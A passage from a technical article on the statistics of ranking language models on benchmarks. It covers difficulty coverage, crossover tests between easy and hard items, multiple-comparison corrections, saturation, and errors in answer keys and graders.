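To calculate W for an even target, Sun and colleagues rescale the difficulties so that the easiest item is at 0 and the hardest at 1. They then pair the items, in order of difficulty, with evenly spaced points and average the distances. For example, a test with four items at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 has target points at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The distances are 0.125, 0.275, 0.325 and 0.125, so W is about 0.21.

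For MATH-500, W is 0.164. Sun and colleagues don't give a value of L for particular pairs of models, so suppose it is 0.4, meaning the gap changes by at most 40 points between the easiest and hardest items. The bound is then 0.4 × 0.164 = 0.0656, or about 6.6 points. A model that leads by more than that on either an even mix or MATH-500 must also lead on the other.

Smaller leads may reverse when the mix of items changes. Suppose A leads by 16 points on the easiest items, B leads by 24 on the hardest, and the gap changes steadily in between. B then leads by 4 points on an even mix. If MATH-500 differs from that mix only by having easier items, its average difficulty is 0.5 − 0.164 = 0.336, and the gap there is 16 − 40 × 0.336, or about 2.6 points in A's favour, which reverses the ranking.

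The bound depends heavily on L. If the gap could change by 100 points along the scale, the bound would be 16.4 points. The bound applies to expected scores, but real scores vary between runs, so Sun and colleagues add a margin of about 4.3 points for 500 items and eight runs per item, at 95% confidence. With L at 0.4, an observed ranking on MATH-500 is then guaranteed to match the target only if the target gap exceeds about 10.9 points, or about 18.7 points with one run per item. These thresholds are cautious, and many rankings with smaller gaps would still match the target in practice.

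The Rasch model only places the items on the difficulty scale here. The bound matters because the two AI models' actual success curves can depart from the Rasch model and cross.

### A survey of 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues calculated W for 25 benchmarks in areas including mathematics, coding, science and medicine. They also measured the largest gap between neighbouring items, as a fraction of the whole difficulty scale. The bounds in the table again assume that L is 0.4.

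| Benchmark | Items | W | Bound, in points | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 7.1 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 6.6 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 5.9 | 0.165 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 0.089 | 3.6 | 0.217 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 0.080 | 3.2 | 0.066 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.036 | 1.4 | 0.113 |

W was at least 0.10 for ten of the 25 benchmarks. ScienceQA has the most items in the survey and also the highest W, so a larger benchmark isn't necessarily more balanced.

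Each benchmark has its own difficulty scale from 0 to 1, so a low W doesn't mean that a benchmark's items range from trivial to extremely hard. CORE-Bench Hard covers its own range evenly, but its easiest items could still be harder than most of ScienceQA. Comparing their difficulty would require a common scale.

Gaps in item difficulty can hide part of a success curve. AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, has no items in a stretch covering nearly 22% of its difficulty scale. If one model overtook another only within that stretch, the benchmark might not show it, and running the same items again wouldn't help. Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10.

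Sun and colleagues' BenchFill method is meant to fill these gaps. A language model rewrites existing items to be harder or easier, other models attempt the new versions, and their results determine each version's difficulty on the original scale. The process repeats until a version's difficulty is close to the middle of the gap. Another model checks the answer, and human experts review the final item.

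Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 32.7%, compared with 35.1% for perfectly placed items and 17.5% for a simpler rewriting method with the same budget. The new items' measured difficulties differed from their targets by only 0.005 on average. This probably understates the true error somewhat, because the method keeps whichever candidate measured closest to the target, and some of that closeness will be luck.

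Another option is to remove items from the crowded parts of the scale. Sun and colleagues did this for eight mathematics benchmarks and compared each one's ranking of models with the average ranking on the other seven. The mean correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing items at random gave 0.895. More than half of the total improvement came from Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three of the eight benchmarks didn't improve.

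### Weighting hard questions more heavily

A third approach keeps all the items but gives more credit for the hard ones. Zhang and colleagues' method, originally called RankLLM and now EIP, works out the difficulty of questions and the competence of models together:

model score ∝ sum, over the questions it solved, of question difficulty / number of models that solved it

question difficulty ∝ sum, over the models that failed it, of model score / number of questions that model failed

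The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The method starts with equal scores and applies the two rules repeatedly until the scores stop changing, which a small adjustment guarantees. A question's difficulty score rises when competent models fail it, and a model gains more from solving questions that few others solve. If two models solved one question and 20 solved another of equal difficulty, each solver of the first would gain ten times as much from it as each solver of the second would from theirs.

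Zhang and colleagues applied this to 30 models and 35,550 questions. The ranking mostly resembled the ranking by accuracy, but some models changed position. Qwen2-0.5B, with 20.2% accuracy, ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, with 30.5%, because it solved 5.5% of the hard questions and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite solved 2.4%.

That example shows the method's main risk. Many of the questions are multiple choice, so a weak model can get some right by guessing, and the method treats a lucky guess on a hard question as strong evidence of competence. A wrong answer key would be worse, since able models would be marked wrong and a weak model that happened to match the key would get a lot of credit.

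The method also assumes that solving a hard question should count for more, which is a value judgment. In one simulation, two models each solved 85 of 100 questions. The first solved 10 medium and five hard questions, and the second solved 11 medium and four hard. Zhang and colleagues defined the first as better, and their method ranked it higher. The Rasch model gave a tie because it is designed to assign equal ability to models that get equal totals on the same items.

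Some evidence suggests that the method's difficulties match human judgement. Twenty people compared 70 pairs of questions, and the majority view agreed with the method on 90% of them, compared with 50% for the Rasch model and 62.9% for a simple count of failures. The Rasch model and the failure count should have given almost the same order, so ties or fitting errors probably affected the comparison. The paper also lists individual agreement rates of only 37% to 74% for its own method. The result is too uncertain to outweigh the weak correlations that Kordi and colleagues found.

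Any weighted total can also put B above A without showing whether B leads at every level of difficulty or only on the hard items. Someone investigating a reversal therefore still needs the separate scores for each level.

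## Testing whether a reversal is more than chance

When model A leads on the easy items and model B leads on the hard ones, either lead may be due to chance. To test for a reversal, an evaluator measures the gap between the models on each group of items, tests whether the two gaps differ, and then tests whether they have opposite signs.

### Measuring the gap on shared items

Suppose both models take the same 400 easy and 400 hard items, and other models' results determined which items count as hard.

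| Items | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 340 | 20 | 8 | 32 | A by 3 points |
| Hard | 90 | 50 | 70 | 190 | B by 5 points |

The gap depends only on the items where the models disagree. On the easy items it is (20 − 8)/400, or 3 points in A's favour. Its standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value, is

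standard error = √((share of items where the models disagree − gap²) / number of items)

The standard error is √((0.07 − 0.03²)/400), or 1.3 points, for the easy items. It is 2.7 points for the hard items, where the models disagree 120 times.

The easy gap is 2.28 standard errors from zero (p-value about 0.02), and the hard gap is 1.83 (about 0.07). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no true difference. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, gives almost the same values.

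Pairing helps because both models face the same lucky or unlucky choice of items. If the models had earned the same scores on separate sets of items, the standard errors would be 2.3 and 3.4 points. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that across 40 pairings of small open models, a formula for separate sets required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired formula.

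### Unequal gaps and opposite gaps

The gap changes by 8 points between the easy and hard items. Since the two groups contain different items, the standard error of this change is √(1.31² + 2.73²), or 3.03 points. The change is 2.64 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.008. This is fairly strong evidence that the true gaps differ.

But the gaps can be unequal without the ranking reversing. If A led by 12 points on easy items and 2 on hard ones, with the same standard errors, the p-value for unequal gaps would be about 0.001, even though A led in both groups.

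The right way to check whether difficulty matters is to test directly whether the easy and hard gaps differ. A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare the results. In the example, the easy gap is significant at the usual 0.05 level and the hard gap isn't, but this doesn't show that difficulty matters. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against the same inference in medicine, because a significant effect in only one subset of patients doesn't establish that the effects differ.

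### The Gail and Simon test

Medical researchers face the same problem when one treatment appears better for some patients and another appears better for the rest. Gail and Simon developed a test for this pattern, which they called a qualitative or crossover interaction, in their 1985 paper *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets*. In a non-crossover interaction, the size of the advantage varies but its direction doesn't.

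The test starts from the hypothesis that there is no crossover. As Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996) explain in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, this means that the true gaps are all zero or positive, or all zero or negative. The test then calculates two sums:

Q₊ = sum of (gap / standard error)² over the groups where A leads

Q₋ = sum of (gap / standard error)² over the groups where B leads

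A large Q₊ is evidence that A leads in at least one group, and a large Q₋ is evidence that B does. Establishing a crossover requires both, so the test uses the smaller sum. With two groups, that sum must exceed 2.71 for significance at the 5% level.

In the example, Q₊ is 2.28² = 5.2 and Q₋ is 1.83² = 3.4. The smaller sum passes, with a p-value of about 0.03, half the ordinary p-value for the hard gap. It is half because, in the hardest case to rule out, A has a huge lead on easy items and the models are exactly tied on hard ones, so chance alone would put B ahead on the hard items half the time.

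With two groups, the test is equivalent to testing each lead in its observed direction and keeping the larger p-value. With k groups, the formula is

p = sum, for h from 1 to k − 1, of C(k − 1, h) / 2^(k−1) × P(χ²ₕ > Q)

Q is the smaller of the two sums, C(k − 1, h) is the number of ways to choose h groups from k − 1, and χ²ₕ is a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom (the sum of h squared standard normal variables). The formula assumes that one model has an overwhelming lead in one group and that the models are exactly tied in all the others, so the observed difference in each tied group is equally likely to fall on either side of zero.

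The choice of measure can affect the result, as it does in data from Gail and Simon's paper that Boos and colleagues reproduce. In a trial with four subgroups of patients, one treatment had the higher three-year disease-free rate in one subgroup, and the other treatment did in the remaining three. When the test uses differences in those rates, the smaller sum is 4.28 and the p-value is about 0.09. When it uses log relative hazards, which compare how quickly patients relapse or die, the sum is 6.52 and the p-value is about 0.03. An evaluator should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

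SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* calculates the test from differences in proportions between two groups of subjects, which would ignore the pairing when two models take the same items. Held's *gailSimon*, a function for the statistics language R, accepts any list of gaps and standard errors, so it can use the paired values directly.

The test often misses real crossovers, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two models keep the same order. Boos and colleagues simulated six patterns of true crossover in trials with 200 patients, and the test detected them between 4% and 76% of the time. In the 400-item example, if the true gaps were 3 points for A and 5 for B, a new test of the same size would show a significant crossover only about 42% of the time.

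Medical experience also suggests caution when a test finds a reversal. In their 1991 article *Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients*, Yusuf, Wittes and colleagues advised that apparent crossovers "should generally be disbelieved" because they had usually failed to replicate consistently. That advice may be too pessimistic for AI models, which can differ greatly in training and method. Still, researchers have little excuse not to repeat the comparison on new items, since this usually costs much less than repeating a clinical trial.

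### Choosing one pair out of 45

The p-value of 0.03 is valid only if the evaluator chose these two models before seeing the results. Ten models make 45 pairs. If someone searched all 45 and reported the most striking reversal, they need to adjust the p-value for that search.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For the crossover test, 0.03 × 45 exceeds 1, so the corrected value is capped at 1. For the test of unequal gaps, the corrected value is about 0.37. Neither result is significant after correction. To be significant, a single pair would need an uncorrected p-value below 0.05/45, or about 0.001.

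Holm's correction is less strict than Bonferroni's because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result. But both use the same threshold for the smallest p-value, so if the pair with that p-value isn't significant under Bonferroni's correction, it won't be under Holm's either. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies Holm's correction to every pair tested, including any the user might prefer to leave out of the report.

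To see why the correction is needed, suppose the ten models differ greatly on easy items but are equally good on hard ones. No pair truly reverses, but each has about a 3.3% chance of producing a crossover result as strong as the one in the example, so on average 1.5 of the 45 pairs would do so. If the models were equally good on both groups of items, the average would be only 0.1, so the correction can be much stricter than necessary. The evaluator usually doesn't know which situation applies.

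On questions about beliefs, DeepSeek-R1 led DeepSeek-V3 by 11 points at order 1 and trailed it by 41 at order 4. The published totals don't show how often both models answered the same question correctly, but even the formula for separate sets of items gives a crossover p-value of about 0.003. Multiplying by the 36 possible pairs among the study's nine models raises it to about 0.12.

That correction is probably too harsh here, because R1 and V3 are a natural pair to compare, a reasoning model and its standard counterpart. Correcting for only the four such pairs discussed earlier gives a p-value of about 0.01. Choosing orders 1 and 4 also leaves room to pick a favorable comparison, which the test can avoid by using all five orders at once. The p-value for this pair is then about 0.03 before any correction for the number of pairs. The reversal still looks real, but the evidence is weaker than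 the 41-point gap suggests because it is limited by the smaller lead at the easy end.

Even ordinary rankings often lack enough data. Kotawala called a gap unresolved if the benchmark had fewer items than a paired test would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Of the 40 pairings of small models, 11 were unresolved before correction and 14 after. Every gap of 2 points or less was unresolved, and every gap above 5 points was resolved before correction. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* found that random subtests reversed 11% to 35% of near-tied pairs, depending on the benchmark.

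### Repeated runs and clustered items

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Running each model several times reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

When each model is run several times, the right approach is to average its results on each item, subtract one model's average from the other's, and treat the items as the units of analysis. If prediction noise accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the hard-item differences, five runs per model would reduce the standard error from 2.7 points to about 1.9, and even unlimited runs would leave it at about 1.6. Treating the results of the five runs as 2,000 separate items would give a standard error of 1.2 points, which is too small.

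Errors of this kind may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard errors in the 400-item example were 40% too small, the crossover p-value would rise from 0.03 to about 0.14.

Items can also come in clusters, such as ten questions about one passage. If one model misunderstands the passage, it may miss several of them, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. The usual adjustment multiplies the variance by a design effect:

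design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

The intra-cluster correlation measures how similar the differences between the models are across questions in the same cluster. With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, so standard errors grow by about 20%. In the example, the p-value rises to about 0.03 for unequal gaps and about 0.06 for the crossover.

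Large clusters can have a much greater effect. MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 academic questions, has 14 subjects with an average of 859 questions each. Kotawala found that the fourth and fifth models on one leaderboard were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap reliably. Adjusting for subjects raised the number needed to 13,621, more than the whole test contains. The gap was concentrated in particular subjects, so a different selection of subjects could have changed it considerably. Among nine pairs of neighbouring models, the test could not reliably detect four of the gaps before the adjustment and six after it.

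If a passage has both easy and hard questions, the two gaps are not independent, which violates an assumption of the Gail and Simon test. The evaluator can instead resample whole passages many times, recalculate both gaps each time, and use the results to test each lead separately. The reversal counts as more than chance only if both leads pass.

### Confidence sets for ranks

A leaderboard with more than two models can show a range of plausible ranks for each one. The evaluator finds a model's range by testing it against every other model and correcting for the number of tests. If a leaderboard has ten models, and two are significantly better than the model being ranked and five are significantly worse, its range is third to fifth.

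Whether a difference in rank looks like more than chance depends on the unit of analysis. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on 57 subjects from the academic test MMLU. The models' ranks were clearly distinct when each answer was treated as a separate unit. But when they used subjects as the units, which is the right choice for predicting performance on new subjects, the uncertainty ranges for the ranks overlapped, and three models could plausibly have been fourth.

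A popular shortcut for estimating the uncertainty in a model's rank is to resample the data repeatedly and record how the rank varies. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), ranges produced this way contained the true ranks only about 66% of the time when models were tied, compared with about 98% for ranges based on pairwise tests.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, March 2026) extended the idea to rankings that change with the prompt. It used votes in which people compared two models' answers. Its statistical model gives each AI model a utility, which determines how likely people are to prefer its answers and can vary with the prompt's features. The method then builds confidence intervals for the differences between utilities and converts them into sets of plausible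 ranks.

In one analysis, five older models changed order as prompts grew longer. The changes in estimated rank are weak evidence by themselves, because the method draws each model's utility as a straight line against prompt length. Any two lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, although possibly at an impossible length. The confidence sets give a more cautious picture:

| Prompt length, in tokens | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna-7b |
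|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 87 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| 240 to 350 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 1–5 |
| 1,127 or more | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

For short prompts, GPT-4-1106 is clearly first and Vicuna-7b clearly last. For the longest prompts, any of the five models could hold any rank. So although the estimated order changes, the data don't establish that any pair reverses between short and long prompts.

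A second analysis, of ten newer models, found a clear reversal, but between kinds of task rather than levels of difficulty. Grok-4 ranked last on complex coding prompts and first on creative ones, and each time its confidence set contained only that rank. Prompts tagged only as complex allow something closer to a difficulty comparison, but on those, nine of the ten models had at least five plausible ranks.

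Confidence sets are useful for spotting reversals across a leaderboard, but a direct test is better for one pair of models chosen in advance, because two models' sets can overlap even when the difference between the models is significant.

### Planning a test

A planned test needs enough items to detect both leads. With an 80% chance of detecting each one, the chance of detecting both would be only 64%. Aiming for 90% in each group gives 81% overall. For a crossover test at the 5% level, the number of items needed in each group is approximately

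items = 8.56 × (share of items where the models disagree − gap²) / gap²

If the gaps and disagreement rates in the example are typical, the test needs about 660 easy items and 1,020 hard ones. Correcting for a search through all 45 pairs raises the multiplier from 8.56 to about 18.8, so the test then needs roughly 1,450 easy items and 2,240 hard ones. Detecting gaps half as large would take about four times as many items.

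Evaluators should be careful when using general-purpose calculators to work out how many test items they need. Kotawala showed that several common ones calculate the number for separate samples, and that applying a standard-looking adjustment for pairing then gives about half the correct figure. In one example, the result was 515 items when the test needed 1,028.

It also helps to decide how large a lead must be to matter. In the example, the crossover test supports a reversal of some size, but the evidence that the leads exceed one point in each direction is weaker (p is about 0.07). With thousands of items, a reversal of a fraction of a point could be statistically significant but make no practical difference.

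Before running the models, the evaluator should write down which pair of models to compare, where easy ends and hard begins, how many items and runs to use, and how large a lead would matter. Trying five cutoffs between easy and hard on each of 45 pairs would mean 225 tests, which would inflate the false-positive rate. Adding items until the result becomes significant also inflates it, unless the test is designed for repeated looks at the data.

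If the evaluator already has the results, they can randomly divide the items in half, use one half to choose the pair of models and the cut between easy and hard items, and run the test once on the other half. This leaves fewer items for the test, so a fresh set is better when one is available.

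## Checking for ceilings, floors and wrong answer keys

When two models both solve nearly every item (a ceiling) or almost none (a floor), a few answers decide which one leads.

Suppose model A has an ability of 3 on the Rasch scale and model B has an ability of 2.

| Item difficulty | Model A | Model B | Gap, in points | Items needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 | about 1,500 |
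| 2.5 | 62% | 38% | 24.5 | about 60 |
| 6 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 2.9 | about 570 |

A is one unit more able than B in every row, but their scores are nearly equal on the easiest and hardest items. The last column gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, if the models take separate sets of items. With only 200 easy items each, B would score higher than A about one time in ten.

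### How much information an item carries

An item says more about a model's ability when a small change in ability would change the chance of success a lot, compared with the randomness of a single answer. Under the Rasch model, P rises with ability at a rate of P(1 − P). The variance of a right-or-wrong answer is also P(1 − P). Information is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

information = (P(1 − P))² / (P(1 − P)) = P(1 − P)

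An item's information is largest, at 0.25, when P is 50%. It is 0.018 when P is 98.2% and 0.007 when P is 99.3%. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A hundred items that A solves half the time would give a standard error of about 0.2 units for its ability. A hundred items of difficulty −2 would give a standard error of 1.2, which is more than the difference between A and B.

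A test stops ranking two models reliably when the expected gap between their scores is less than about 2.8 standard errors, the gap needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. The score at which this happens depends on the number of items and on how different the models are.

MATH-500 is now too easy to separate the best models reliably. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found the top scores packed between 98.2% and 99.2%, or between 491 and 496 right answers out of 500. Even if the highest-scoring model's four errors were all among the nine made by the lowest-scoring model in that range, the two would disagree on only five items. An exact paired test would then give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

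*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes a saturation index by Akhtar and colleagues, exp(−R²), where R is the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the gap's uncertainty. An index of 0.9 or more means very high saturation. MATH-500 has an R of 0.30 and so an index of 0.91. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a study of 60 widely used benchmarks found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. The index covers only the top of the leaderboard, so a saturated test may still rank weaker models well.

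### Limits that all models share

On a four-option item, a model that knows nothing still has a 25% chance of success. At the other end, even a very able model may slip. Adding a lower and an upper limit to the Rasch model gives

P = lower limit + (upper limit − lower limit) × Rasch probability

A ceiling and floor shared by both models can't reverse their expected order. As long as the ceiling is above the floor, P still rises with ability, so A has the higher expected score at every difficulty.

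Guessing shrinks the gap between models' scores and adds noise, which can make their order very hard to see. With four answer options, A and B would score 28.6% and 26.3% at difficulty 6, and the number of items needed to tell them apart rises from about 570 to 6,400. With gaps this small, the observed order depends on luck, wrong answer keys and formatting failures.

### Limits that differ between models

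Now suppose A loses 5% of its answers for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as badly formatted output, while B loses 1%. The upper limits on their accuracy are then 0.95 and 0.99.

| Item difficulty | Model A (ability 3) | Model B (ability 2) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 94.4% | 97.2% | B by about 3 |
| about −0.7 | 92.7% | 92.7% | tie |
| 3 | 47.5% | 26.6% | A by about 21 |

This is a true reversal in expected scores, so more data would confirm it. Ability alone doesn't explain it, because describing each model now takes a second number. The same was true of the hypothetical reasoning model that spoiled 10% of its puzzle answers, whose second number was an upper limit of 0.90.

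Models can also have different lower limits. If B guesses when it doesn't know and A leaves the answer blank, B would score 26.3% at difficulty 6 and A only 4.7%, while A would still lead slightly at difficulty −2. Giving a quarter of a mark for each blank would remove B's advantage from guessing.

Real models have failures of this kind. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up parts of 15 older benchmarks and studied the errors that models still made. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number, and did so 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Other models had no trouble with that question.

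The same data show how a few answers can create an apparent reversal when models score near the ceiling. On the three simplest arithmetic sets, with 421 items in all, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors and o1-mini made two. On 268 high-school mathematics items, Claude made 21 errors and o1-mini made five. Chance is very unlikely to explain o1-mini's lead on the harder items, but it could easily explain Claude's two-answer lead on the arithmetic sets (p = 0.5 in an exact paired test).

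### Wrong keys and faulty graders

When models score near a test's ceiling, the few items that still separate them are also the most likely to be faulty. Vendrow and colleagues found that on most of the benchmarks they examined, more than half of the models' apparent errors came from bad questions or wrong answer keys.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 questions and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. These errors include unclear questions and questions with several right answers, as well as wrong answer keys. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the checked questions had errors.

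The corrected rankings are weaker evidence than they look. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to joint first in virology once the faulty questions were removed, but it had trailed the leaders by only three questions in 100. On the 43 clean questions, it led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by one question. Some other changes are too large for wrong answer keys to explain. In human sexuality, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 37% to 94% and GPT-4 from 91% to 43%, which looks more like a formatting problem or a difference between runs.

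Graders can also mark correct answers wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to audit six benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors, they attributed 194 to the questions or reference answers, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

| PHYBench | Original score | Corrected score |
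|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol moved from last to first. The audit favoured it somewhat, because the physicists reviewed only questions that it had failed and then dropped 13 faulty ones. But dropping them could have raised its score to 30.5% at most, so most of the gain came from better grading. Its new lead over Gemini is one successful attempt out of 348, so the correction removed a 20-point gap but did not establish a new ranking.

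Wrong keys can also create a false reversal on hard items. An easy item with a wrong key looks hard because most models are marked wrong on it, stronger models most often. For example, suppose the hard group of a two-option test mixes items of difficulty 6 with wrongly keyed items of difficulty 1. A leads by 1.5 points on the difficulty-6 items but trails by 7.5 on the wrongly keyed ones, so B leads overall when more than about 16% of the group's keys are wrong.

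That share is plausible for a group of questions chosen because a strong model failed them. Auditors examined 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt and found 86 of them faulty.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to detect wrong answer keys. For each item, they compared a curve on which abler models do better with one on which abler models do worse. They used 114 models and about 21,000 items. An AI model that weighed several strong models' opinions judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys. The method is good for choosing which items to check, but deleting everything it flags would be a mistake here, because an item that abler models get wrong more often may be part of a real reversal rather than have a bad key.

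Land and Bikel also found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score other models' answers, matched 78% of the detected wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on the answers or tuned too closely to the benchmarks. On a test with 5% wrong keys, that extra agreement would add 2 points to a model's score, more than A's lead over B on easy items.

The practical remedy is to read the failures. Two models that score 98% on 500 items have at most 20 failed items between them, which someone who knows the subject can check in an afternoon. Hard items that only the weaker model got "right" are also worth checking, because an audit of failures alone will miss cases where a model's answer matched a wrong key.

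### Failing easy items after solving harder ones

A model that solves a hard problem but fails an easier one seems to contradict the idea of a single ability. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a benchmark called ConsisEval to measure how often this happens. It has 732 pairs of items, and the harder item in each pair requires everything the easier one does and more. In one pair, the easier item is to find how many bedrooms two houses have, and the harder item is to find how many windows those bedrooms have.

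GPT-4 Turbo, the most consistent model, had a 92.2% chance of solving the easy item if it had solved the harder one, averaged over three subjects. In coding, the chance was 88.1%.

These results are compatible with the Rasch model. An AI model with a 95% chance of solving the easy item and an 80% chance of solving the harder one will, by chance, fail the easy item and solve the harder one in 4% of pairs (0.05 × 0.8). GPT-4 Turbo solved 85.5% of the easy coding items overall, so it was more likely to solve an easy item when it had solved the harder one in the pair, as expected if both depend on a single ability.

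ConsisEval has one possible reversal, between two small models. ChatGLM3-6B led Qwen1.5-7B by 9.9 points on easy coding items and trailed it by 4.5 points on hard ones. With 164 pairs of items, the gap on hard items is about one standard error.

Newer models still fail easy items. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on well-known logic puzzles and altered versions, some of which were trivial. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often because they repeated the familiar solution. METR's data also include failures on very short tasks. In Ansari and colleagues' audit, a particle physics problem asked for the sum of three numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the numbers correctly on all four attempts, but each time it added their reciprocals instead.

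Slips like these keep a model's maximum score below 100%. They can reverse a ranking only if one model makes them more often than the other.

### Which differences rescaling can remove

A leads B by 1.1 percentage points on easy items and by 24.5 on items of difficulty 2.5. Whether the lead really changes depends on the scale. In log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), it is exactly 1 for both sets of items.

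*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) makes this point about memory experiments. The percentage recalled may not rise in proportion to the information stored in memory, so psychologists could not safely conclude, as they often did, that people forgot faster in the condition where recall fell faster. Stretching the scale without changing the order of the scores can make such a difference disappear or even reverse.

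In a crossover, by contrast, A scores higher on easy items and B scores higher on hard ones, and no rescaling that preserves order can change which model leads on either set. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call crossovers nonremovable and the other cases removable. They regard ceilings and floors as symptoms of a wider problem of scale, which can arise even when scores are far from either extreme.

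So A's smaller advantage on easy items may only be an effect of using percentages, whereas B overtaking A on hard items is a change in the models' order. The rule applies only to true expected scores. It covers rescaling the score at each difficulty level, but not changing how unequal tasks are averaged, which can change the order, as the harmonic mean did for BIG-Bench Extra Hard. A crossover could also come from either a difference in skill or just badly formatted answers.

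### Testing agents only on mid-difficulty tasks

Items near 50% carry the most information, so one option is to drop the rest. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. At the edges of that range, P(1 − P) is 0.21, which is 84% of its maximum.

Across eight agent benchmarks, Ndzomga compared rankings on selected tasks with rankings on the full benchmark. The middle band cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% on the seven benchmarks with enough mid-difficulty tasks. These are the average rank correlations for equal numbers of tasks:

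| Tasks kept | Correlation with full ranking |
|---|---|
| Middle band | 0.910 |
| Easiest | 0.894 |
| Even spread of difficulty | 0.875 |
| Random | 0.816 |
| Hardest | 0.638 |

This is good evidence that the tasks in the middle band alone can reproduce an overall ranking. Ndzomga advises against using them for claims about absolute capability, and recommends running the full benchmark after a large jump in capability. On SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, only four of the 65 tasks fell in the band.

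The band also depends on earlier agents. A task that half of them solved may be too easy to measure a new one well. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by choosing each item to suit the current estimate of the model's ability. With one-fiftieth as many items, this method gave more valid and less noisy results on MMLU than random sampling.

Both approaches can hide a crossing. In the example with upper limits of 0.95 and 0.99, the average of A's and B's scores is between 30% and 70% on items with difficulties from about 1.5 to 3.3, and A leads by 16 to 22 points throughout that range. The crossing is at −0.7, where both models score about 93%, so a mid-difficulty test would never show that B is better on easy items. Adaptive testing can also miss this, because it quickly stops giving able models easy items.

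The low correlation for the hardest tasks could come from noise or from real reversals. Ndzomga attributes it to noise, because a task that every agent fails doesn't help rank them. One way to check is to split the hardest tasks in half and rank the agents on each half. If the two rankings agree with each other but not with the full ranking, the order probably changes on hard tasks. If they don't agree with each other, noise may be the whole explanation.

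For routine rankings, using only the middle band is a sensible way to test fewer items. Checking for a reversal also requires many easy and hard items. Detecting B's 3-point lead on easy items in the example would take about 770 items per model by the formula for separate samples, but the largest of Ndzomga's eight benchmarks has only 307 tasks.

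## Fitting an item response model and reading the order

Once an evaluator has enough easy and hard items with sound answer keys, they can check whether a single ability for each AI model can explain the results. The Rasch model is the simplest model that assumes this. Two common extensions fit real data better but have the same implication for rankings.

### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model treats all items as equally good at separating strong AI models from weak ones. The two-parameter model, or 2PL, gives each item a discrimination as well as a difficulty:

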